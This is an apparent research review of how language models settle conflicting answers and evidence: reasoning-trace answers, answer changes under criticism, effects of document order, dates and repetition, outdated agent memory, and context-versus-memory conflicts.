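Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, compared answers within a single trace. Every 512 tokens, they copied the trace, ended the reasoning in the copy and asked for an answer, while the original continued. At each point, π is the probability that the model's current answer is right, and Φ is the probability that its final answer will be right. Stopping improves accuracy only when π is greater than Φ. A forecast of Φ alone isn't enough to decide whether to stop, since a trace with a 50% chance of ending correctly might have a current answer that is 75% or 25% likely to be right.

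In one study, researchers took 379 places where R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had just reached a correct answer to a MATH500 problem, and continued the reasoning four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Even a perfect rule for when to stop would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for this model and 2.5 for the 7B version.

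Longer reasoning can look more harmful than it is because easy problems finish first, leaving a larger share of hard ones among the unfinished traces. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5B model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points, but the traces still unfinished at 4,096 tokens had improved by 8.5 points since 2,048.

Much of this extra reasoning does not change the answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their eventual answer. Not all of those tokens are wasted, because a model may abandon the answer after first reaching it and return to it later.

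Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a later claim could displace a right answer. At 90 points in the model's reasoning, they inserted "Wait, I made an error earlier" and a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it gave the inserted answer 64% of the time and the right one 32% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it reached the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

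A stated answer can also override the reasoning before it. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), when a wrong answer line followed correct reasoning, models with 3 and 8 billion parameters gave the wrong answer 56% and 65% of the time. When a correct answer line followed corrupted reasoning, they were right 95% and 99% of the time. The effect comes partly from the line being presented as the answer, not only from its position at the end. On a test without such a line, the models were more sensitive to the early part of the reasoning.

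### Sending disagreements to other models

Shen and Yao resolve differences between the intermediate and final answers by consulting other models. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini each solve the question without seeing either answer, the traces or one another's work. If two of them agree on a new answer, the method returns it. Otherwise it returns whichever of the original two answers has more votes. Shen and Yao give no rule for ties.

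In one GPQA-Diamond question, particles fly from the centre of a detector towards its walls, and many decay on the way. At a Lorentz factor γ of 20, a third reach the walls. A higher factor means the particles move faster and last longer, and the task is to find the factor at which two thirds would reach the walls. The surviving share is e^(−k/γ), where k is a constant, so k = 20 ln 3 and γ = 20 ln 3 / ln 1.5, or about 54. Qwen3-8B's intermediate answer was 54, but in its full reasoning it treated the relationship as proportional and ended with 40. The other models answered 54, 54 and 40, so the method returned 54.

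Shen and Yao explain the benefit of using different models with a simple quantity. If p is the voters' average accuracy and κ is the share of their wrong votes that fall on the most popular wrong answer, then

Δ = p − κ(1 − p).

Δ is the expected lead of the right answer. Adding votes makes the right answer more likely to win when Δ is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose p is 0.4. If 90% of the errors agree, as they might with repeated runs of one model, Δ is 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.14. If only half of them agree, Δ is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.10. Hiding the candidates protects this lead because voters can't copy a wrong answer they haven't seen. If each voter had seen a wrong candidate and copied it with probability γ, the lead over that answer would become (1 − γ)Δ − γ. With Δ at 0.10, the lead would turn negative once γ exceeded about 9%.

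The table gives averages over seven tests, with tokens relative to full reasoning.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Tokens | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 70.8% | 1.00 | 72.5% | 1.00 |
| Stopping early when confident | 67.8% | 0.87 | 70.6% | 0.82 |
| Four models read one another's answers, then vote | 72.6% | 3.80 | 74.0% | 3.73 |
| Sending disagreements to other models | 73.8% | 2.68 | 75.0% | 2.62 |

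The method beat full reasoning in 12 of 14 comparisons. Its largest gain that looks reliable was on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, where Qwen3-4B rose from 59% to 66%. The method uses about 2.6 times as many tokens as ordinary reasoning. The abstract's figure of "47.2% fewer tokens" is its largest saving relative to a different method, in which models read one another's answers. Stopping early scored lower than full reasoning on average, so generally preferring the later answer is a sensible default, even though it fails in particular cases.

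The GPQA-Diamond results are inconsistent. The method can change an answer only when answers disagree, and Qwen3-4B had just 4 disagreements in 198 questions, yet its reported score rose from 101 right answers to 118. The final answers that entered the method may have come from a different run than the baseline. Without this test, Qwen3-4B's average gain falls from 3.05 points to 2.1. Qwen3-8B had only two disagreements on the same test, but the method still used 2.63 times as many tokens as full reasoning. Early stopping alone used 1.61 times as many, and adding a full run brings the total to 2.61, which again suggests two separate runs.

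It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the other models being different and how much from their being better. Shen and Yao do not report how accurate the three models are on their own. When three copies of Qwen3-8B replaced them, accuracy on the disputed questions fell from 55% to 25% on MuSiQue, but only from 56% to 51% on MuSR. That replacement changed the voters' ability as well as their diversity. There is weak evidence that diversity helps, since the original three models still raised the score when the base model was Qwen3-Next-80B, by five questions on MuSR and four on MMLU-Pro.

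### Showing a model its first answer

Unlike these experiments, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) isolates what happens when a model can see its earlier answer. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, without writing any reasoning. It was then told what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was, and it answered again. In half of the conditions it could see its first answer, and in the others "xx" replaced that answer.

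Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When another model disagreed, the rates were 39% and 85%. Some of the changes with the answer hidden come from randomness in sampling, so keeping the first answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Gemma's confidence is better evidence of bias because, without new information, it was well calibrated when the answer was hidden but about 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible.

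Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% confident in option B and a model with 70% accuracy chooses A. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in B should become

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63,

so it should keep B. With its own answer hidden, Gemma moved on average 2.58 times as far as this rule requires. In the example, that would take its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch. It even tended to switch when its initial confidence was below 77% and the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, which makes the advice worthless. It gave supporting advice only slightly too much weight. GPT-4o showed both tendencies as well.

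Simple copying doesn't explain why Gemma kept visible answers. In an easy task about which of two numbers was even, it changed 74.5% of the wrong answers that the researchers had put in its turn, and 8.8% of its own answers. However, the bias toward keeping visible answers disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) similarly found that models were more confident in an answer in their own turn than in the same answer from a user.

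Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, found no such effect of authorship. Qwen3.5-27B answered four-option MMLU-Pro questions with a few sentences of reasoning, then received a note from "another participant" that gave an answer, with or without an argument. The table covers questions the model got right only some of the time.

| Note | Right answers abandoned after a wrong note: first solution not shown | Shown | Wrong answers corrected after a right note: first solution not shown | Shown |
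|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 27.6% | 1.9% | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Answer with an argument | 40.2% | 20.5% | 95.0% | 71.4% |

Seeing its first solution made the model more likely to keep its answer, whether right or wrong. An argument could still change the answer, but a note that only stated a different answer had much less effect. When the model's first answer was right, presenting the solution as another participant's work reduced the effect of a note that only stated a wrong answer by 22.2 points, compared with 22.3 when the solution was in the model's own turn.

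The two studies may disagree because Kumaran and colleagues showed the model only an option letter, which gave it little to judge by except the letter's source. Ni showed a worked solution, which includes reasons regardless of who wrote it. Ni also tested bare answers from another participant, but too many of those runs were unfinished to draw a conclusion. The studies also used different models, so it is still unclear when authorship matters.

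A model that abandons its answer can retain the information behind it. According to Ni, *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that hiding an agent's earlier answer nearly doubled how often it gave in to a wrong majority. When agents couldn't see their earlier answer and gave in, their hidden states still contained the intermediate fact behind that answer, in all four models tested. Agents that had never answered also had this fact in their hidden states, so the agents that gave in may have worked it out again from the question. When the earlier answer was visible, the Llama model retained almost none of this information.

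An earlier answer can also affect answers to other questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put "Yes" or "No" in a model's turn after a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then asked whether chess is physically demanding. The measure was how much the first answer shifted the log-odds of the second:

κ = log-odds of "Yes" after "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after "No".

In each of 22 open models, removing a single direction from the hidden states across a band of layers left at most 17% of this effect. Removing a random direction left at least 75% in the instruction-tuned models. The models therefore use this internal record of their earlier answer, and this is stronger evidence than a probe could provide. But the effect doesn't always favour consistency. In one version of Qwen3-4B, changing only the system prompt reversed how its attention heads responded to the direction.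 Armstrong tested the models with reasoning switched off, so the same direction may not explain why wrong answers persist through a long reasoning trace.

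## Order, repetition and dates when supplied claims conflict

A prompt can also contain a contradiction before the model writes anything. One message might say that Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day and another that they lay 15. An experimenter can swap the two statements, repeat one or add a date, and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the answer then changes, the reason is the order, the repetition or the date.

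Models that choose between two of their own answers nearly always take the later one, but order has no such consistent effect when the claims are supplied to them. In some experiments they favor the first claim, and in others the last. Similarly, moving the denial in Islam and colleagues' logic puzzles helped some models and hurt others.

### Six kinds of conflict

In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built ContextConflict, a dataset of 5,781 items covering six kinds of conflict. Each item has a question and several pieces of evidence. Three of the kinds have a single right answer, while the other three call for a summary that covers all the evidence.

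| Kind | What differs between the pieces of evidence | Required output | Accuracy of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential | The conclusions that follow from combining statements | An answer | 25–44% |
| Misinformation | Some findings are true and others are false | An answer | 28–62% |
| Temporal | Each statement holds at a different time | An answer | 20–68% |
| Perspective | Opinions on a disputed question | A summary | – |
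| Granularity | The level of detail | A summary | – |
| Ambiguity | The person or thing that a shared name refers to | A summary | – |

None of the seven models reached 50% on inferential conflicts. They range from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and all are well behind the best models of late 2026.

Yang and colleagues do not report accuracy on the same questions without the conflicting evidence, so we can't tell how much of this is due to the conflicts. Some of the labels are also debatable. One inferential item asks whether Miroslav Venhoda, a Czech choral conductor, loved music. The evidence is that people who write music manuals are often enthusiastic about music, and that scholars of chant can have other motives. These statements are compatible and don't establish whether he loved music. The expected answer is "Uncertain", but the instructions allow that answer only if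 different pieces of evidence lead to conflicting results.

In a misinformation item, one true finding supports the answer "Yes", and two false ones support "No". The evidence doesn't show which findings are false, so a model relying only on the evidence it was given would have good reason to answer "No". A low score on such items may mean the model followed the majority of its sources.

Yang and colleagues also trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to tell conflicting evidence from consistent evidence. For most kinds of conflict, the AUROC rose above 0.85 in the middle or later layers, which they take as a sign that the model is aware of the conflict. But they made the consistent prompts mainly by removing the conflicting evidence, so the conflicting prompts were longer and contained more documents. The probes could have detected these differences instead. They stayed near chance on news reports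 that differed only in emphasis, so length did not always reveal the conflict. Replacing the removed evidence with the same amount of agreeing text would be a fairer test.

### Measuring what each document contributes

Yang and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, to find out which evidence a summary relies on. One of their questions is what Peter Cusack is known for. The first document describes a musician, and the second a rugby league player with the same name.

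Suppose a model writes a summary that is mostly about the musician. A separate small model then scores how likely that summary is when it sees neither document, one of them, or both. The score is the average log-probability per token, so a score closer to zero means a more likely summary. These scores are invented:

| Documents shown | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | −3.0 |
| Musician only | −1.6 |
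| Player only | −2.4 |
| Both | −1.4 |

Adding the musician document raises the score by 1.4 if it comes before the player document and by 1.0 if it comes after. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 1.2. The player document's gains are 0.6 and 0.2, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The two values add up to 1.6, the total gain from both documents, so the musician document's share is 75% and the player document's is 25%.

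With two documents, the paper's Balance score is the difference between the shares, here 0.5. Despite its name, a higher score means a less balanced summary. With more documents, the method averages over every possible order of adding them, and Balance becomes a Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. On 108 summaries, the measure agreed only moderately with two human raters, about as well as they agreed with each other.

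In Llama-3.1-8B's summaries, the first document's share was 69% for ambiguity, 38% for granularity and 35% for perspective. An even split across the average number of documents would be roughly 34%, 19% and 22%. Yang and colleagues found that all seven models relied more on earlier evidence.

The largest of these figures is weak evidence about contradictions, because it comes from items where both documents can be true, such as one about a musician named Peter Cusack and another about a rugby player with the same name. The granularity items are compatible by definition. Only the perspective items contain incompatible positions, and the shift towards the first document was smaller for those.

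The first document might also have been the most informative one. Yang and colleagues shuffled the documents to check whether the bias persisted. On perspective items, "Evidence 1" then had a share of 47% in Llama-3.1-8B and "Evidence 2" had 27%, with similar figures for GPT-OSS-20B. If "Evidence 1" means whichever document came first after shuffling, this is good evidence that position matters. If it means the document that was originally first, the result is evidence against a position effect, because the same document would have dominated wherever it stood. Yang and colleagues do not say which they mean, though the first reading is more natural. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) also found that summaries of several news articles were closest to the article the model read first.

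### Steering towards all the evidence

Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias toward the first document by steering the model's hidden states. They averaged the hidden states recorded with each document alone, then subtracted the state recorded with all the documents together. The result should be a direction that leads away from the first document. Adding it at every step raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 20% to 39% on temporal conflicts, from 25% to 37% on inferential ones and from 28% to 35% on misinformation. Its summaries also became more balanced.

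GPT-OSS-20B gained 10 points on inferential conflicts but less than one on temporal ones, and its granularity summaries became slightly less balanced.

Correcting the position bias probably explains only part of the improvement. For comparison, Yang and colleagues steered the model with a direction that makes it rely more on its whole context, regardless of order. This alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on temporal conflicts to 35%, which accounts for about four fifths of the improvement. They don't report a control using a random direction.

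### When the later source wins

*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite preference in an experiment on seven small open models. The models had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They received a written summary and a series of numbers that contradicted it, and had to predict whether a risk would be high (above 0.5) or low at a given time.

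In one prompt, a patient's risk rises from 0.74 to 0.96 between 14:02 and 14:09. According to a later summary, the risk stayed relatively low from 14:26 to 14:33. The question is about 14:34, so the right answer is "low". The models chose between A and B without writing any reasoning, and the researchers read the choice from the probabilities of the two letters.

The models were nearly always right when given only the correct source. When given both the correct source and a conflicting one, they were generally more accurate if the correct source came second. The Qwen3 models relied more on numbers than on text, and some of the larger ones scored below 50% when the text was correct. Llama and Mistral relied more on text.

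Dates strongly influenced the models' answers. When the two sources covered different periods and the newer one was always correct, most models followed it, but many still did better when it also came last in the prompt. Following the newer source makes sense in this task because its observations are closest to the time in the question.

Signs of unreliability had less influence than dates. To mark a source as unreliable, Carletti and colleagues added a note to summaries saying they came from partly corrupted data, and deleted half the values from sets of numbers. The models often followed the unreliable source anyway. For the numbers, this isn't clearly a mistake, because missing values don't make the remaining ones wrong. In one example the remaining values are 0.36, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16, which still clearly indicate a low risk. The comparison between dates and reliability is therefore somewhat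 biased against the models.

The models did worst when an outside forecasting tool contradicted the observations. When the observations came before the forecast, Qwen3 and Gemma often scored close to zero. The forecasts were always wrong by design, but the models could not have known this, and a forecast answers the question more directly than past data does. Even so, the same observations influenced the models much more when they came after the forecast.

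### Order against the description of the source

A model may prefer one answer regardless of order, so swapping two documents is not enough to measure the effect of order. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, therefore tested Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, on four versions of every conflict. In each conflict, an official guideline recommends one word and a team update recommends another, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", two ways of managing projects. In this example, e is the log-odds that the model picks "Waterfall".

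| Version | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall |
| e₂ | Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile |
| e₃ | Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile |
| e₄ | Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall |

"Waterfall" comes last in the versions e₁ and e₄ and first in the other two, so the effect of position is

(e₁ + e₄ − e₂ − e₃) / 4.

A negative value means the first block has an advantage. If the model is generally biased toward the word "Waterfall", all four values rise equally and the bias cancels out. In pilot runs without this design, word bias alone caused a swing about six times as large as the position effect Fitch later measured in the main comparison.

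Averaged over 13 pairs of words, the model favoured the first document in all ten variants of the prompt, but how strongly depended on the wording. Each variant presented the same disagreement in different surrounding text. The bias score, which is half the difference in log-odds between the two positions, ranged from −0.17 to −0.88, where negative values favour the first document. Moving a word from second place to first therefore multiplied its odds by about 1.4 in the weakest case and about 5.9 in the strongest. The bias tended to be larger when the two documents were identical apart from the recommended word.

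How a source was described mattered more than where it appeared. In the main comparison, presenting a recommendation as the team update instead of the official guideline multiplied its odds by about 8, and placing it first multiplied them by 1.7. That matches what Carletti and colleagues found about dates and reliability, since a recent but informal source beat an official one. Fitch changed the headings and the sentences together, so it is unclear which caused the effect. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) similarly reports that preferences for certain sources could outweigh even the strong position bias of Llama-3.1-70B.

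### Repetition

Repeating a claim adds no evidence, but it can still change a model's answer. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested four models on disputed yes-or-no questions such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?" After each model answered, it received up to ten documents, all opposing its answer. The documents were either different texts from the web or paraphrases of a single text. The table shows how often the models changed their answers.

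| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

For Llama-3.1-70B, different documents worked better when there were only one or two of them, and paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe statements they have heard repeatedly. A simpler possibility is that the paraphrases persuaded better because they were clearer. A GPT-4o model wrote them, whereas the different documents were passages scraped from websites, and the dataset labels three quarters of its documents as weak evidence. One passage that supposedly argues against the diamond industry is just a bibliographic reference. Having the same model rewrite the different documents too would separate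 the two explanations.

Repetition mattered less when the prompt already contained a document for each side. Models then changed their answers less often, and for Llama-3.1-70B the advantage of paraphrases shrank or disappeared. Some smaller models still responded more to repeats. With one document on each side, order had a small effect. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the document supporting it came first.

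The models flagged these contradictions about 90% of the time or more, but they were much worse at explaining their answers. When Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its decision most if removed, it named the right one for only 26% of questions. With about nine documents per question, random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

### Documents that a model has to open

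Models that search for their own evidence show the largest order effects. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models questions about invented people and events. The first page of search results always showed one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. Each result was a nine-word preview, and the model had only three actions for searching and opening documents.

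Putting the wrong document above the right one made models more likely to give the wrong answer. The increase was 26 percentage points for Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 for MiniMax M2.5. GLM-5 had the smallest clear effect, 7.6 points, but it declined to choose in 89% of trials. Too many of Fable 5's responses were missing to tell whether the order affected its answers.

When the models instead received all the evidence in full, Xiao and Yu detected an order effect in only one of the ten, Qwen3-Next. The models did not have to search, but they also had more text to judge by, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of searching. If they nearly always answered correctly with the full evidence, order could not have changed many answers.

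In some models, document order affected the answer by determining which documents the model read. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document, but gave it in 43% of the trials where it didn't. This can't explain the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which opened the right document in 193 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

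| Study | Models | Task | What varied | Claim favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Seven, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5 | Summarising several documents | Order | The first |
| Carletti and colleagues | Seven open models with 1.7–14 billion parameters | Predicting a high or low risk | Order, dates, reliability, forecasts | The last, the newer, and often the tool's forecast |
| Fitch | Gemma 4-e4b | Choosing between two recommended words | Order, description of the source, wording | The first, but the team update by a wider margin |
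| Naphade | Llama-3.1-70B and three others | Answering yes-or-no questions | Repetition, order | The repeated claim and, slightly, the first |
| Xiao and Yu | Ten, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Searching for an answer | Order of results | The first when searching, usually neither when given everything |

### Why the direction differs

Training can lead language models to favour the beginning and end of a text. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list in any order usually began with the first items. Models that had to recall only the last few items did best at the end of the list. When the GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, they recalled the beginning and end better than the middle.

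Items at the end have an advantage because the training task required recent items more often. Ordinary text probably has a similar effect, since the next word usually depends most on the words just before it.

The advantage of the beginning is less obvious, because the task of recalling the whole list valued every position equally. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it partly to causal masking, the rule that a token can draw only on the tokens before it. If a prompt contains "16 eggs" and later "15 eggs", the model can use the first number while processing the second, but the second can't change the hidden states already computed for the first. Early text can therefore affect the processing of more tokens than late text can.

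They tested this with two other kinds of network. A recurrent network, which also reads from left to right, favoured the beginning, but T5, whose encoder reads a text in both directions, did not. They also looked for attention sinks, attention heads that put most of their weight on the first token. Disrupting the layers with such heads removed the advantage of the beginning but barely affected recall of the last few items.

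T5 differs from GPT-2 in more than masking, and none of the lists contained a contradiction. The experiments explain how both tendencies can exist in one model, but they don't predict which will be stronger in a particular prompt.

The summarization task probably explains part of the emphasis on earlier documents. The models trained on lists tended to start their summaries at the top, and some of Yang and colleagues' prompts asked for only two or three sentences, which leaves little space for a fifth document. A short summary can neglect later documents even if the model considers them equally credible.

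The output format can't be the whole explanation, though. Carletti and colleagues and Fitch both gave small models two sources and read a one-token choice without any reasoning, yet they found opposite order effects. Fitch's models could copy the answer from the text, while Carletti and colleagues' models had to turn a trend into a prediction and then into a letter. Carletti and colleagues' sources were also longer, with up to 16 dated numbers, so the first source was further from the question. Either difference might matter, and so might the choice of models. The obvious next step would be to run both tasks on the same model, which none of these studies did.

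Reasoning before answering seems to weaken order effects. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right option in multiple-choice questions through positions A to D and measured the gap between a model's scores at its best and worst positions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap from 15.3 to 5.1 points in Qwen3-1.7B and from 8.1 to 1.5 in DeepSeek-V4, but it stayed at 3.6 in GPT-5.2. Naphade found that reasoning made almost no difference, but asked for it only after the model had answered.

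The cause of an order effect can depend on how many documents a model is given. A model can hardly overlook one of two short statements, so any order effect must come from how it chooses between them. If it is given twenty documents, it may also fail to find the right one. When Li and colleagues put the answer in one of twenty English documents, its position changed accuracy by only 2 to 7 points. In *Lost at the End* (2026), which used images as well as text, models did 16 to 26 points better when the right document came first than when it came last. Neither experiment tested conflicting claims, so the results are a poor guide to which claim a model would favor.

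### Old and new values in an agent's memory

These conflicts often arise in AI agents that keep notes between sessions. When a fact changes, the notes may hold both the old and new values, and a search can return both. *When Context Changes* (2026) describes the resulting errors as a competition between statements, and distinguishes this from human forgetting because both statements remain fully visible to the model.

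In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured how much an outdated value harms a model's answers. They gave models numbered statements from a synthetic memory and told them that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. An early statement might say that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one that Thomas Kyd did. The correct answer in the test is Kyd, even though Beaumarchais wrote the play.

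For each of 74 questions, the prompt contained the new value and three unrelated statements. A second version replaced one of the unrelated statements with the old value, which kept the length about the same. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6%, and Qwen3-14B's from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 cases where a right answer became wrong, the model gave the old value.

Retrieving more of the memory lowered accuracy. In another test with 100 questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 45% right when it was given about four statements and 32% when it was given about 34, although the newest value was included every time. A system's designers could therefore confirm that their search finds the right fact and still get mostly wrong answers.

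The models may have favored the old value because it always came first, or because it matched what they had learned in training. Old values in this test are often common knowledge, such as Beaumarchais having written *Figaro*. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest reversing which value is newer or using unfamiliar names. Prior knowledge may also explain why these models neglected the numbering while Carletti and colleagues' models usually followed the dates, since no model could have learned an invented patient's risk at 14:34 in training.

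*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that in all 39 models tested, old information disrupted recall of new information more than new information disrupted recall of old. The models declined to answer in only 8.6% of the failures caused by old information, so a user would rarely have had a warning. According to *Unable to Forget* (2025), the errors change as updates to a value accumulate. At first a wrong answer tends to be a recent value, then a much older one, and eventually a value that was never in the text.

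The safest remedy is to remove replaced values before the model sees them and store the history elsewhere. Both Qwen models answered all 74 questions correctly when the old value was absent. Telling the model which value is newer is less reliable. Poikarayil and colleagues stated the rule explicitly in their prompt, but Qwen2.5-7B still gave the old value in 41 of the 74 cases.

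## When what a model remembers conflicts with what it reads

In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contains only one of the two claims, unlike when an agent's notes hold both an old and a new value. The model learned the other claim in training. If a document says that London is the capital of Poland, the model has to choose between the document and what it learned, which is that the capital is Warsaw.

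Two studies seemed to disagree about whether models rely on what they remember or what they read. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) found that models often kept the answer they had memorised, while *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models readily gave it up. Later work reports that 47% of answers came from memory in the 2021 study, and 96% came from the text in the 2023 study.

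### How convincing the text is

Both studies use the memorisation ratio,

M = m / (m + t),

where m is the number of memorised answers and t the number of answers taken from the text. A model that gives 30 memorised answers, 50 from the text and 20 others has a ratio of 30/80, or 37.5%. The ratio leaves out the other answers, so a low ratio can overstate how often a model followed the text.

Longpre and colleagues replaced the right answer in a passage with another name, so that one passage said the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. Among responses that gave either the original answer or the substitute, the share giving the original varied widely between questions. For one model, it was 27.1% when the answer had also appeared in its question-answering training and 1.5% when it had not.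 For the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, it reached at least 50% on answers seen in that training.

Much of this reliance on memory probably came from how the researchers trained the models. The retrieved training passages did not always contain the answer, so training rewarded the models for ignoring them. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the 27.1% fell to 1.9%.

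The 96% figure is also selective. It matches ChatGPT's result on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. On the same questions, GPT-4 followed the text 91% of the time and Google's PaLM 2 84%. On another set, which requires several steps of reasoning, the small model Vicuna-7B followed the text only 55% of the time.

The best evidence on why the studies differ comes from a comparison within the 2023 study. When Xie and colleagues only swapped names, as Longpre's group had done, the same models tended to keep their memorised answers. One altered text read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument," where the rest of the sentence still points to Washington. ChatGPT answered Washington D.C., although the prompt told it to use the evidence. The models were more likely to adopt a false answer when ChatGPT wrote a new passage supporting it.

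These passages were more coherent, but they also contained invented evidence. One said that Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France, citing an official government website and a royal palace. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of coherence from the effect of the added detail.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Every model chose the text's answer more often when a coherent, fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced a single false sentence. The increases ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

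Length alone doesn't explain this. Placing unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the rate from 29% to 93% in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, but lowered it by 28 points in Qwen3-4B. Repetition may explain part of the effect, since a passage that elaborates on a claim can state it more than once. Stating the false sentence twice brought the rate to at least 85% in every Pythia model.

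The wording of the question mattered even more. When "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" followed a false sentence, Qwen3-14B almost never preferred the memorised capital. When "Of course, the capital of Poland is" followed the same sentence, it preferred the memorised capital in 95% of cases. "Of course" suggests that common knowledge should follow. Any single percentage for how much a model relies on its memory therefore depends heavily on the prompt.

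Models also sometimes follow the text only because they have no memory that conflicts with it. For example, Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any of the test's books unaided.

Xie and colleagues found that models returned to their memorised answer much more often when the prompt also contained a passage supporting it, and called this a strong confirmation bias. The evidence is weak for ChatGPT, which gave the memorised answer 43% of the time on PopQA when there was one passage on each side, slightly less often than an unbiased reader would. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4, which still gave the memorised answer half of the time when two of the three passages opposed it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) had reported a similar bias in older systems when only some of the retrieved documents were altered.

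### The three-regimes proposal

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that studies of these conflicts disagree because they examined different situations. If the model sees only a contradicting document, the quality of the document should matter most. If the model's own answer also competes with the document, the result should depend on how well the model has learned the fact. If the instructions specify which source to use, they should outweigh everything else.

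To test this, Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 PopQA questions, such as who directed the film *Supercock*, and gave them a one-sentence document naming the wrong person. In some runs, the model first gave its own answer and then read the document, preceded by "New source disagrees". In another test, with 100 questions, the prompt included an instruction to use the model's own knowledge. The table shows how often each model followed the document. The second column is an average over all the questions, partly calculated from the paper's figures.

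| Model | Right with no document | Document alone | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62% | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49% | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

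Every document was a bare assertion, so the claim about document quality went untested, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges. The results even suggest a limit to that claim. Four of the five models followed these assertions at least 96% of the time, so a recent model doesn't need a persuasive passage. It may be enough that nothing in the text looks wrong. Llama 4 Maverick's results also don't fit the proposal, because the subject's fame already made a large difference when the model saw the document alone.

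Once they had answered, four models clearly resisted conflicting text more on famous subjects. But the models were right on only 40% to 62% of the questions unaided, so many of the "memories" were guesses, probably more often for obscure subjects. The difference may therefore partly reflect models abandoning guesses rather than knowledge. Restricting the comparison to questions that each model could answer would show how much of the difference remains.

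The effect of the model's own answer is also unclear. Kumaran et al. and Ni had already found that models keep an answer more often when they can see it, which would explain the drop even if memory played no special role. The phrase "New source disagrees" appeared only in these runs and may have made the models more cautious.

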